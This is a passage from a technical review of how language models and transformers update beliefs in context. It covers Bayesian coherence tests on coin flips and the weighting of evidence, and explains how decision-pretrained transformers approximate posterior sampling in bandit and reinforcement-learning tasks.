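In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, alignment training lowered the prior probability of unwanted behaviour but did not make that behaviour harder to learn in context. This interpretation takes the fitted parameters to be the model's actual prior and task knowledge, which makes sense only if the model updates roughly as the formula assumes.

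### Updates of the wrong size

We can test a model's coherence without knowing where its prior came from by asking the same model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this for everyday statements. In one example, the competing hypotheses are that someone's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that this person prefers reading social observers. For hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule gives

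log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is the model's actual update, and the right side is the update implied by its own likelihoods. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two, computed here over 6,460 cases in ten categories. The models were only pretrained, not instruction-tuned. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families.

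| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope of actual on expected updates | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
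| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |

Across all the models tested, the BCC rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But the BCC is a correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the updates are large enough. A model that always moved its log-odds by half the required amount would have a perfect BCC. The slope of actual updates against required ones was below one for every model. Even with the highest slope in the table, 0.482, evidence that should multiply the odds by four would typically multiply them by only about two. Imran and colleagues found smaller slopes where the models gave the evidence a low probability, so unusual phrasing may explain part of the shortfall.

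The choice of measure also affects whether larger models appear more Bayesian. Fluri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. They measured the size of the errors, and Imran and colleagues suspect that this penalized the larger model for its confident predictions.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also found errors in the other direction. It tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each model saw up to 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and after each flip answered a multiple-choice question about the next one. The model's estimate was the probability it gave to the "heads" option, averaged over different orders of the options.

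Larger models separated the three coins more clearly. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next flip a 76/102 chance of heads, or about 0.745, so a prediction near 1 would be overconfident.

The question may be partly responsible. If heads has a probability of 0.745, "heads" is always the best answer, so a model trained to choose the best answer could give it nearly all the probability without having misjudged the coin. But how the flips were presented also mattered, because the small models could give visibly different predictions when Samanta and colleagues put the same flips into a single prompt.

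They also tested whether models use their inferences. In one task, a model saw 50 film ratings from one of four types of user and had to predict the user's rating of another film. A Bayesian would infer the user's type and use it to predict the rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably lead to accurate predictions.

### The same prediction with different evidence behind it

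A model can give the correct probability for the next coin flip and still misjudge how much evidence supports it. Under a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.5 after one head in two flips and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises it to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction a belief's content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they gave a model old evidence with a share π of heads, added m new flips with a share κ of heads and fitted the new prediction as

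p = c + aπ + Sκ

The weight is w = m × a/S, where m is the number of new flips, a is the remaining influence of the old evidence, and S is the influence of the new flips. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen 64 old flips and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

Li and colleagues presented the old evidence either as a full record of the flips or as a summary of the counts. Both forms give the same information about the coin, so 64 flips should count as 64 in either one. The table shows how many flips they counted as in nine open models when the models were asked for the probability that the next flip was heads. None of the models reasoned in writing before answering.

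| Model | Weight of a 64-flip record | Weight of a 64-flip summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Larger models did not have weights closer to 64. The weights also changed when the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips, although a Bayesian would compute both answers from the same posterior. In Qwen3.5-397B, for example, the summary's weight fell from 25 to 9.

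Llama-3.1-8B's predictions depended even on the layout of the flips. When 16 new flips followed a 64-flip record on a separate line, their influence S on the model's next-flip prediction was 0.36, almost twice the Bayesian value of 0.20. When the new flips were on the same line as the record, they had no influence.

Li and colleagues propose that the models recompute each answer from the text instead of keeping a running count. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, they prevented every token after the 64-flip record from attending to the first 48 flips. The last 16 flips had 34% of the full record's influence on the prediction and 29% of its weight. Recomputing the answer can still be Bayesian. The hand-made coin counter described earlier also collects all the flips again for every prediction, but it gives them the correct total weight.

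Reasoning in writing before answering corrected the weight in three Qwen models, which then counted 64 flips as between 58 and 67 in both forms. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record with 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. The correct weight therefore came from written arithmetic rather than an implicit update during a single pass through the network.

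Li and colleagues also tested three frontier models from 2026. They could see only these models' replies, so they asked for a whole number without an explanation and collected four replies to each prompt. They tested two of the open models in the same way. The weights below are for the question about the next flip.

| Model | Weight of a 64-flip record | Weight of a 64-flip summary |
|---|---|---|
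| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 |

Gemini and Claude came close to the Bayesian answer in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary too little weight. Claude's reasoning can't be turned off, and it reasoned on 98% of the prompts. Gemini reasoned on 5%, even with reasoning turned off. We can't tell from the replies whether the models reached the correct weights by updating implicitly or by counting before they answered.

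### Why the results seem to disagree

Falck and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Gupta and colleagues from similar coin data, partly because the two groups tested different properties. The discount rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to their models satisfies the martingale property for any γ. After many flips with γ = 0.8, it becomes the earlier rule that moves the prediction one-fifth of the way towards each new flip, so the prediction can change when we shuffle the flips. Discounting therefore violates order invariance for a fixed coin, but it can't explain the drift that Falck and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues supplied every flip themselves, so their test couldn't reveal drift in sequences that a model generates.

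The findings that models update too little and that they update too much conflict less directly than they seem to, because Imran and colleagues compared each pretrained model with its own likelihoods, while Samanta and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with an outside standard. Larger models' updates correlated more strongly with the expected updates in the first study, and larger models separated the coins more clearly in the second, but neither result implies that the updates were the right size.

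A test that stops at a single prediction can miss differences in how far a model updates on new evidence. Li and colleagues matched records and summaries of 64 coin flips so that models stated almost the same probability of heads from either, then added the same 16 flips to each. In five of the six models they ran themselves, the new flips moved the answer 1.6 to 2.5 times as far with one form as with the other. A calibration test before the new flips would have given both forms nearly the same score.

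## How does a transformer learn from rewards in its context, and does it sample from a posterior?

In in-context reinforcement learning, a model with fixed weights uses the actions and rewards in its context to choose better actions. The main difficulty is that the model observes only the outcome of the action it took, so its choices affect the evidence it receives. This doesn't happen when a model predicts coin flips, because its predictions don't change how the coin lands. With rewards, one unlucky result can lead the model to drop a good action, and it then never receives the rewards that would have corrected the mistake.

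The simplest setting is a bandit, a decision problem in which each action has an unknown average reward and only the chosen action's reward is seen. The name comes from slot machines, so researchers call the actions arms. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.9, and each pays nothing otherwise. A model with uniform priors over the two success rates tries each arm once, and A happens to pay while B doesn't. Its estimates are then 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If it always pulls the arm with the higher estimate, it has about an 85% chance of pulling A, the worse arm, forever, because it returns to B only if A's estimate falls below 1/3.

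In bandit problems, regret is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Feder and Urbanke used the same word for extra prediction loss. In this example, each pull of A adds 0.4 to the regret, which reaches about 40 after 100 pulls. A good method has to keep trying uncertain arms long enough to find the best one, without wasting too many pulls on bad ones.

### Acting on a draw from the posterior

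Posterior sampling draws one environment from the posterior, takes the action that is best in that environment, and adds the result to the evidence. An environment is what earlier sections called a task, but with rewards. In bandit problems, the method is usually called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson.

Suppose both success rates have uniform priors, and A has paid 3 times in 4 pulls and B once in 2. The posterior density of A's rate at x is 20x³(1 − x), and the posterior probability that B's rate is below x is 3x² − 2x³. The probability that A is the better arm is therefore

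∫ 20x³(1 − x)(3x² − 2x³) dx = 5/7

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. A posterior sampler draws a rate for each arm and pulls the arm with the higher draw, so it picks A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7. With ten times as much evidence in the same proportions, it would pick A about 97% of the time. Exploration fades as the evidence builds up, and nobody has to choose when it should stop.

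*Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration* (Jiang, Ke and van Hasselt, 2023) describes each draw from the posterior as a hypothesis that the agent tests by acting as if it were true. If the hypothesis is wrong, the results tend to lower its probability, and the agent moves on to another. But in environments more complicated than a small bandit, it is hard to update the posterior and to find the best plan for each draw.

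### Training on the best action

A transformer might avoid both calculations by learning to output the action probabilities directly. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a network for this in four steps:

1. Draw an environment from the pretraining distribution.
2. Collect a context of actions and rewards in it, for example by acting at random.
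3. Label the context with the action that is best in that environment.
4. Train the network to predict the label from the context, using log loss.

The researchers call the result a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). They have the training label because they generate the environments themselves. At test time, the network receives only the context.

As with next-item prediction, the ideal network matches the frequencies in its training data. Among all the training contexts with 3 successes in 4 pulls of A and 1 in 2 of B, A is the better arm in 5/7 of the environments, so the ideal network gives A a probability of 5/7. In general,

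P(label is a | context) = Σ p(environment | context) × I(a is best in that environment)

where the sum runs over environments and I is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The right-hand side is also the probability that a posterior sampler takes action a. If we sample actions from the ideal network's output, we therefore get posterior sampling, although nothing in the training asked the network to explore.

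Sampling is essential when the network collects its own context. When the context is a fixed record of past data, Lee and colleagues take the most probable action. This is sensible when one arm is clearly best, but the arm most likely to be best may not have the highest expected reward. Suppose one arm has a success rate of 0.60, while the other's rate is 0.65 with probability 0.6 and 0.10 with probability 0.4. The second arm is probably better, but its expected reward is only 0.43, compared with 0.60 for the first.

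### What the equivalence assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that DPT and posterior sampling produce the same distribution of behaviour under three assumptions. The network must match the conditional label probabilities exactly, pretraining must cover every context that can arise, and the actions in the training contexts must depend only on earlier observations, not on hidden knowledge of the environment. They call the third assumption compliance.

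The probability of a context in a given environment is a product over its steps:

Π p(action | earlier context) × p(reward | action, environment)

Under compliance, the first factor is the same for every environment, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The choice of actions then affects which rewards appear in the context but is not itself evidence about the environment. A random policy and a well-designed learning algorithm can therefore supply training contexts for the same ideal network, provided both could produce the same contexts.

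An expert who already knows the best arm would break this condition. Suppose the expert had collected the context above, pulling the better arm with probability 0.7 each time. The four pulls of A and two of B would then favour A by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Combined with the odds of 5 to 2 from the rewards, this raises the probability that A is better from 0.71 to 0.93. A network trained on expert contexts should learn to use the choice of arms as evidence, and would be overconfident on contexts where the arms were pulled at random.

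In environments with states, such as a navigation problem, an action changes where the agent is as well as the reward it receives. Posterior sampling draws one environment at the start of an episode and follows the best plan for that environment until the episode ends. A network that predicts each action separately could in effect make a new draw at every step, heading for one possible goal and then another. The version of DPT in the proof also receives the states and actions from earlier in the episode, which keeps its choices consistent. The version in the experiments does not receive this history, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a convenient approximation. The two versions are identical for bandits.

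The equivalence lets DPT inherit the guarantees for posterior sampling. Consider environments with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. If test environments come from the pretraining distribution, the expected regret over K episodes is at most of order

H^(3/2) S √(AK)

apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles this bound, so the average regret per episode halves.

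### How well DPT performs

The main bandit test used five arms with average rewards between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Lee and colleagues trained on contexts of up to 500 pulls. On new bandits from the same distribution, DPT's total regret matched that of Thompson sampling and of the upper confidence bound method (UCB). UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far, with a smaller bonus for arms pulled more often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. DPT also matched Thompson sampling when it had to choose an arm based only on a fixed record of past pulls.

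In a second test, the average rewards depended linearly on a few hidden features of the arms. The training contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT did much better than that algorithm and almost as well as LinUCB, which is given the features. A posterior sampler with the right prior would do the same, because the labels come from the environments and are not affected by the Thompson sampler's mistakes. The theory bounds regret at order d√K for d features and K pulls, compared with √(AK) for a method that ignores the features, where A is the number of arms. With 10 features and 1,000 arms, the first bound is about a third of the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

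DPT also worked in a dark room, a grid where an agent receives a reward only at a goal it can't see. Random behaviour earned an average total reward of 1.1 per episode. Given a record of such behaviour as context, DPT averaged 61.5, even for goals missing from pretraining.

The main practical limitation is that pretraining requires knowing the best action in every training environment. Lee and colleagues relaxed this requirement by training a separate agent in each environment with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and using the agents' actions as labels. Performance in the dark room stayed close to that of the original DPT.

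### Other training targets lead to other behaviour

Training on the best action is only one way to produce a network that learns from rewards in its context, and the ideal result depends on the training target.

| Method | Training target | Ideal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | The best action in the environment | Posterior sampling |
| Algorithm distillation | The next action of a learning algorithm | A copy of that algorithm |
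| RL² | Total reward over several episodes | The Bayes-optimal policy |

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) train a transformer to copy a reinforcement learning algorithm. They first run the algorithm separately on many tasks and save each complete history, from the first unskilled actions to the final skilled ones. The transformer then learns to predict each action from the history before it. Because the actions improve over time, predicting them accurately requires the transformer to produce slightly better behaviour than its context contains.

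This only works if the context is long enough to show improvement. In one navigation task, learning began to appear when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. The training histories must also show an agent learning. Laskin and colleagues compared a network trained on such histories with one trained only on expert behaviour. When both were given a record from a half-trained agent, the expert-trained network kept performing at roughly the same level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal.

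A network trained to imitate a learning algorithm can learn faster than the algorithm itself. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a history, the network learned to make roughly as much progress in one episode as the algorithm had made in ten. But the algorithm reached slightly higher final performance, and if it never learns to solve a task, the network can't learn how from its histories.

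Lee and colleagues compared DPT with algorithm distillation in the dark room. Both did well when the context contained expert data. With random data, DPT did much better because it was trained to predict the best action, whereas algorithm distillation is trained to predict actions only somewhat better than those in the context.

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a network with memory to directly maximize its total reward over several episodes. The best possible result is the Bayes-optimal policy, which by definition has the highest expected total reward under the prior over environments. Unlike posterior sampling, this policy takes into account how useful new information will be in the time that remains.

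For example, suppose arm A is known to give a reward with probability 0.6, while arm B's success rate has a uniform prior, with mean 0.5. The table shows the expected total reward from starting with each arm and then playing optimally.

| Pulls left | Start with A | Start with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

With up to three pulls left, the Bayes-optimal policy stays with A. With four, it tries B first, because enough pulls remain to benefit if B turns out to be good. A posterior sampler tries B with probability 0.4 in every row, the probability that B's rate is above 0.6. It explores even on the last pull, when the information is useless.

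Posterior sampling can also explore too little. For example, a two-armed bandit might have a third action that gives no reward but reveals which arm is better. With 100 pulls left, giving up one reward for this information could easily be worthwhile. A posterior sampler would never choose the third action, because it isn't the best action in any environment the sampler could draw.

RL² has the more ambitious target, but that doesn't guarantee a better network. It has to discover how to explore well by trial and error during training, whereas DPT learns from correct labels. In the dark room, DPT reached a higher final return than RL². Algorithm distillation matched RL² in the dark-room tasks that Laskin and colleagues tested, even though RL² had trained on a billion steps of interaction.

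**Sampling an explicit model.** Jiang and colleagues separate inference from sampling and planning. Their transformer reads the context and outputs a probability for each link in a small graph that models the environment in simplified form. A program draws one graph from these probabilities, finds the best plan for that graph with a standard algorithm, takes one step and repeats. In a game about transforming stones with potions, this method came close to an exact posterior sampler in how quickly it adapted and how it balanced exploration with reward.

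In this design, anyone can inspect the posterior, whereas DPT outputs only action probabilities. But training needs the correct graph for every environment. The network also treats the links as independent, so even if the evidence showed that exactly one of two links exists, it could still sample a graph with both or neither.

### How much data does imitation need?

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse DPT and algorithm distillation together. In both, one algorithm collects the context and an expert supplies the actions that the network learns to predict. They show that the trained network approaches the expert's average action probabilities given the context. If the expert always takes the best action, sampling from this average is Thompson sampling. If the expert is the algorithm that collected the context, the average is that algorithm's action probabilities.

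Suppose the transformer can represent the ideal solution. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the difference in total reward between the trained network and the ideal algorithm is then at most

T² √(RC/n)

Here T is the number of steps, n is the number of training records, and C measures how many algorithms the network could represent. R measures how much the records differ from those the ideal algorithm would collect.

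R is 1 in algorithm distillation, because the same algorithm generates the contexts and supplies the actions to imitate. In DPT, R can be very large. Suppose the ideal algorithm would always pull a particular arm, while the training contexts come from choosing between two arms at random. Each pull then doubles R, so after 20 pulls R is about a million, and the bound requires about a million times as many training records. DPT's good results with random contexts suggest that the bound greatly overstates the data needed. The mismatch that R measures is still a real problem, because once the network collects its own context, that context will contain long runs of pulls on a single good arm, which may have been rare in training.

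Lin and colleagues also prove that transformers can represent these algorithms. LinUCB needs a ridge regression estimate, which successive layers can compute by accelerated gradient descent. The number of layers grows roughly with √T. For Thompson sampling in linear bandits, they show that layers can also compute matrix square roots, which describe how the uncertain coefficients vary together. For environments with few states, 2H + 8 layers are enough for a version of UCB. All these constructions replace standard softmax attention with a simpler kind, and the proofs don't show that training finds the same solution.

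### Preferences instead of rewards

Numerical rewards can be hard to define, and people often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, February 2026) adapts DPT to contexts that contain only comparisons. In one version, the context shows which of two actions is better at each step, and in the other it shows only which of two whole trajectories is better.

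Their simplest method keeps DPT's labels, so by the same argument the ideal network samples from the posterior over environments given the comparisons. The likelihood depends on how probable each preference is in each environment. In the experiments, a preference for one option over another had probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in their hidden scores. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, so a single comparison is only moderate evidence.

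The other two methods don't require knowing the best action. For step-by-step comparisons, the network learns to make preferred actions more probable and rejected ones less so. Its output then reflects how strongly an action tends to be preferred, not the probability that it is best, so this method isn't designed for posterior sampling. For whole trajectories, a separate transformer first estimates a reward for each step, and an existing method for learning from rewards then uses those estimates.

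In the dark room, DPT with full rewards did best overall, but the preference methods matched it when the context contained high-quality behaviour. In a robot-arm task, the step-by-step method without labels did better than DPT. Dong and colleagues suggest that best-action labels are less informative when actions are continuous. Comparisons of whole trajectories gave weaker results. All the preferences came from a hidden reward function, so the tests don't show how well the methods would work with inconsistent human judgements.

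### Do trained networks pass the tests for posterior sampling?

The equivalence between DPT and posterior sampling holds for an ideal network, and matching regret is weak evidence that a real network also samples from a posterior. In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues tested the action probabilities directly in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* They define a posterior sampler broadly, allowing any prior and any fixed rule for acting in an environment drawn from the posterior, including rules that don't always take the best action. They derive two conditions that every such sampler must meet.

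The first is sufficient-statistic invariance. For bandits with independent arms, the summary consists of the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm. In the two-armed example, the probability of A must be 5/7 whatever the order of the six results. (For linear bandits, the summary combines these totals with the features of the arms.)

The second is the martingale property, which here applies to action probabilities. Suppose the sampler's next pull is A. By its own prediction, A pays with probability 2/3, which would raise the probability of choosing A next time to 0.774. A failure would lower it to 0.595. The average is

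2/3 × 0.774 + 1/3 × 0.595 = 0.714

which is 5/7 again. Testing this requires a model that generates rewards as well as actions, and DPT predicts only actions. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants with an extra output for rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in the context, and learns from histories that Thompson sampling generated.

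Small four-layer transformers were trained on five-armed bandits, with either Gaussian rewards or rewards of 0 or 1, and on ten-armed linear bandits. Some test contexts came from the network's own choices and others from a fixed policy.

For each invariance test, they drew 5,000 environments and collected a context in each. They changed each context while keeping its summary the same, either by sorting the results from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with new numbers that had the same average. Replacement is impossible when rewards are 0 or 1. They then tested whether the average change in any action's probability differed from zero. For each martingale test, they took one starting context and generated 5,000 continuations from it.

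| Model | Invariance tests rejected | Martingale tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not possible |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

At a significance level of 0.05, an exact posterior sampler would fail only about one test in 20. The transformers failed every test except two martingale tests of GDPT on bandits that pay 0 or 1, which had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. The largest p-value in any invariance test was 0.0002.

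The networks can violate the conditions even without being sensitive to order. Chen and colleagues trained versions of DPT and DPT′ whose predictions couldn't depend on order. Sorting then had no effect, but in the Gaussian bandits where they tried this, these versions still failed every replacement test and every martingale test.

Some of the models nevertheless made good decisions. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, and DPT′, when given fixed records, chose arms almost as good as Thompson sampling's. Both models' action probabilities still differed from those of Thompson sampling.

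### Do these departures matter?

With 5,000 samples, a test can detect differences too small to affect any decision. Suppose a change to the context shifts the probability of A by an average of 0.002, say from 0.714 to 0.716, and the shift varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average then has a standard error of 0.0007, and the p-value is about 0.005. A rejection shows that the network isn't an exact posterior sampler, but we wouldn't expect any trained network to be exact.

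The p-values allow a rough comparison of how large the departures are. With five arms and 5,000 samples, a p-value of 0.013 corresponds to an average shift of about 0.05 standard deviations. That was the lowest p-value among GDPT's five tests that started from 50 of its own pulls in bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, so those departures were slight. A p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which was common for DPT′, means a shift of more than half a standard deviation. That is large relative to the variation in the probabilities, but it could still be a small absolute change if they hardly varied. Chen and colleagues also measured the distance between the network's action probabilities and Thompson sampling's, which is easier to interpret.

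The tests are also too lenient in one respect, because they measure only the average change. A network could raise an arm's probability by 0.2 in half the contexts, lower it by 0.2 in the other half, and still pass. Passing would therefore have been weak evidence of posterior sampling, though this leniency is no reason to doubt the rejections.

The martingale results for DPT′ have a more specific problem, because its reward output learns the reward of the best arm. In the two-armed example, A should give a reward with probability 0.667 when the model pulls it. But if A is the better arm, its expected success rate is 0.722, and DPT′ would learn to use that value. An ideal DPT′ would therefore generate continuations that are too favourable to whichever arm it picks. After one generated pull, the average probability of choosing A would be 0.707 instead of 0.714. Even a network with perfect action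 probabilities could fail the test, so DPT′'s 80 rejections are weak evidence of whether it samples from a posterior. GDPT learns from the rewards of the arms actually pulled, so its results are better evidence.

The invariance tests also use contexts unlike those in training. A history of 50 pulls sorted from the lowest reward to the highest would almost never occur naturally. In the Gaussian and linear bandits, the replacement rewards are nearly twice as spread out as real ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.58 instead of 0.3. An exact Bayesian who knows the noise level would ignore the difference, but pretraining does almost nothing to train a network to respond correctly to such contexts. The failures show that the networks have not learned a general rule based on the summary, but they are less informative about behaviour on ordinary histories.

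Significance tests can exaggerate how far a network departs from Thompson sampling, but regret can also understate it. If two arms have average rewards of 0.60 and 0.59, moving 10% of the choices from the better arm to the worse one lowers the expected reward by 0.001 per pull, or 0.5 over 500 pulls. A network can therefore choose between similar arms with the wrong probabilities and still match Thompson sampling's total reward. These errors would matter more if someone used the action probabilities as a measure of confidence, for example to decide when to stop an experiment.

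Lee and colleagues' regret guarantee assumes that the network matches the posterior probabilities exactly, so it doesn't strictly apply to networks like those Chen and colleagues tested. An approximate guarantee like Lin and colleagues' could still apply, but it depends on how far the network's probabilities are from Thompson sampling's in the contexts that Thompson sampling itself would produce. Tests with sorted histories or replaced rewards don't measure that distance.

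## How does the range of training environments limit what rewards can teach?

A posterior sampler explores only while its posterior leaves doubt about which action is best, and its prior affects how quickly that doubt disappears. In the earlier two-armed example, arm A gave a reward on 3 of 4 pulls and arm B on 1 of 2. With uniform priors over the success rates, the sampler picks A with probability 5/7.

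Suppose instead that in every training environment, one arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each arm was equally often the good one. The probability of the same six results is then

0.9³ × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.006561 if A is the good arm

0.1³ × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.000081 if B is the good arm

The odds are 81 to 1, so the sampler picks A with probability 81/82, or about 0.99.

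### Certainty that comes too early

This confidence is correct if the new environment resembles the training ones. But suppose A gives a reward with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9, a combination that never occurred in training. Under the narrow prior, each reward from A multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. A succeeds more often than it fails, so pulling A tends to make the sampler more certain that A is the good arm.

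After 20 more pulls of A, 12 of them rewarded, the odds favor A by 9⁶ to 1, and the sampler with the narrow prior tries B about once in half a million pulls. With uniform priors and the same 26 results, the sampler would still try B with probability 0.34. Starting from the original six results, the sampler with the narrow prior has about a 59% chance of eventually pulling only A, which lowers its expected reward by 0.3 per pull. The sampler with uniform priors eventually settles on B.

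The narrow prior would do much less harm if the sampler learned from data that someone else had collected. If that data contained equal numbers of pulls of each arm, each pair of pulls, one per arm, would typically divide the odds in favour of A by 3.7. The sampler would soon favour B, although its estimates of the success rates would still be wrong. When it collects its own data, it often stops pulling B before it has seen enough of this evidence.

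A trained network might avoid this trap, because networks can learn a broader prior than their training tasks contain. Experiments that vary the training environments could test whether they do so with rewards.

### Experiments with more environments

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) reported an early result on the number of tasks, using a problem without rewards. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, they made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they applied a new random linear transformation to the images and shuffled the labels. A transformer received labelled images from one task and predicted the label of the next image.

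With few training tasks, the network memorized them and didn't improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it faced, but still failed on new tasks. It learned new tasks only when trained on at least 8,192 tasks. After 99 examples, a network trained only on digits correctly labelled 62% of images of clothing, but only 19% of small colour photographs, where guessing gives 10%. All the training tasks reused the same digits, so adding tasks did not add images. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the number of tasks fairly well, but it tests only one artificial kind of variety.

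*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended the question to reinforcement learning. Each task combines a simulated world of terrain and objects with a game that sets the goal and the rules. Models of the same size scored higher on tests after training on a larger pool of tasks, especially at the lower end of the score range. The larger of two transformers gained more from the larger pool, which suggests that large models overfit more easily to a small one.

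They also compared two pools of equal size but different complexity, and found that low complexity could limit the benefit of larger models. Each pool had its own test set, so the comparison shows how well scaling worked within each pool, but not which pool better prepares an agent for the same new tasks.

In *VINTIX II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) used the widest collection of environments. They trained a decision-pretrained transformer on about 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating. They held out 46 tasks for testing and scored performance from 0% for random actions to 100% for the demonstrator, a policy trained for that task.

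With 2,500 steps of demonstrations in the context, the network scored 102% on new driving tasks and 78%, 92% and 100% in three domains involving energy use and other control problems. It did about as well from an empty context in eight of the ten domains. Demonstrations helped in the other two, both sets of robot manipulation tasks.

These scores don't show how much the variety of tasks contributed, because the new system had 3.2 times as much data as its predecessor, more domains and a different training method. The test tasks also came from the ten training domains. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't transfer to an entirely new domain, because each format of observations and actions needs its own input and output layers.

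They also describe the network's exploration as limited. One possible reason is that its training contexts came from demonstrators with noise added to their actions. Even with noise, a skilled policy's actions contain hints about the environment, which the network can learn to follow but which are missing when it starts with an empty context.

Polubarov and colleagues found that the network's action distribution narrowed as the context grew, which they consider consistent with posterior sampling. This is weak evidence, because any learner that becomes more confident would show the same pattern.

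### When more variety slows later learning

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (June 2026), Seth, Shah and colleagues reported that varied training tasks had both a benefit and a drawback. Their agents kept updating their weights, so this was not in-context learning. The agents had to move around a grid and combine objects in the right order to make a goal object. The researchers could separately vary the wall layout, the objects and the structure of the recipe.

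Variety of any of these kinds reduced the drop in success when an agent moved from one set of tasks to a new one. In a related problem with continuous movement, the drop shrank from about 0.95 with one training recipe to about 0.5 with 1,000.

The result changed when agents went through ten sets of tasks in a row, each combining n layouts with n recipe structures. With n = 16, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the last. With n = 256, agents started each new set near their previous level but hardly improved, and finished the last set at 0.81.

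The network could reach a high success rate on a set with n = 256, even though such a set contains 65,536 combinations, compared with 256 for n = 16. Success on the first of these large sets rose from 0.77 to 0.93 while the network trained on the other nine, without returning to the first. Seth and colleagues conclude that the network kept getting better at what all the sets had in common, at the expense of what was specific to the newest one.

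The same pattern appeared with a transformer, with larger networks and in a physics-based domain, and three continual learning methods did not remove it. The design controls variety much better than *VINTIX II* does. However, the ten-set experiment changed layouts and recipes together, so we can't tell which of the two caused the slowdown. A larger n also means less practice on each task for the same amount of training.

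### Can one set of weights work across domains?

*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) addresses part of this question with a proof. It studies how to estimate the value of a state, which is the total future reward an agent can expect from that state under a fixed policy, with later rewards counting for less.

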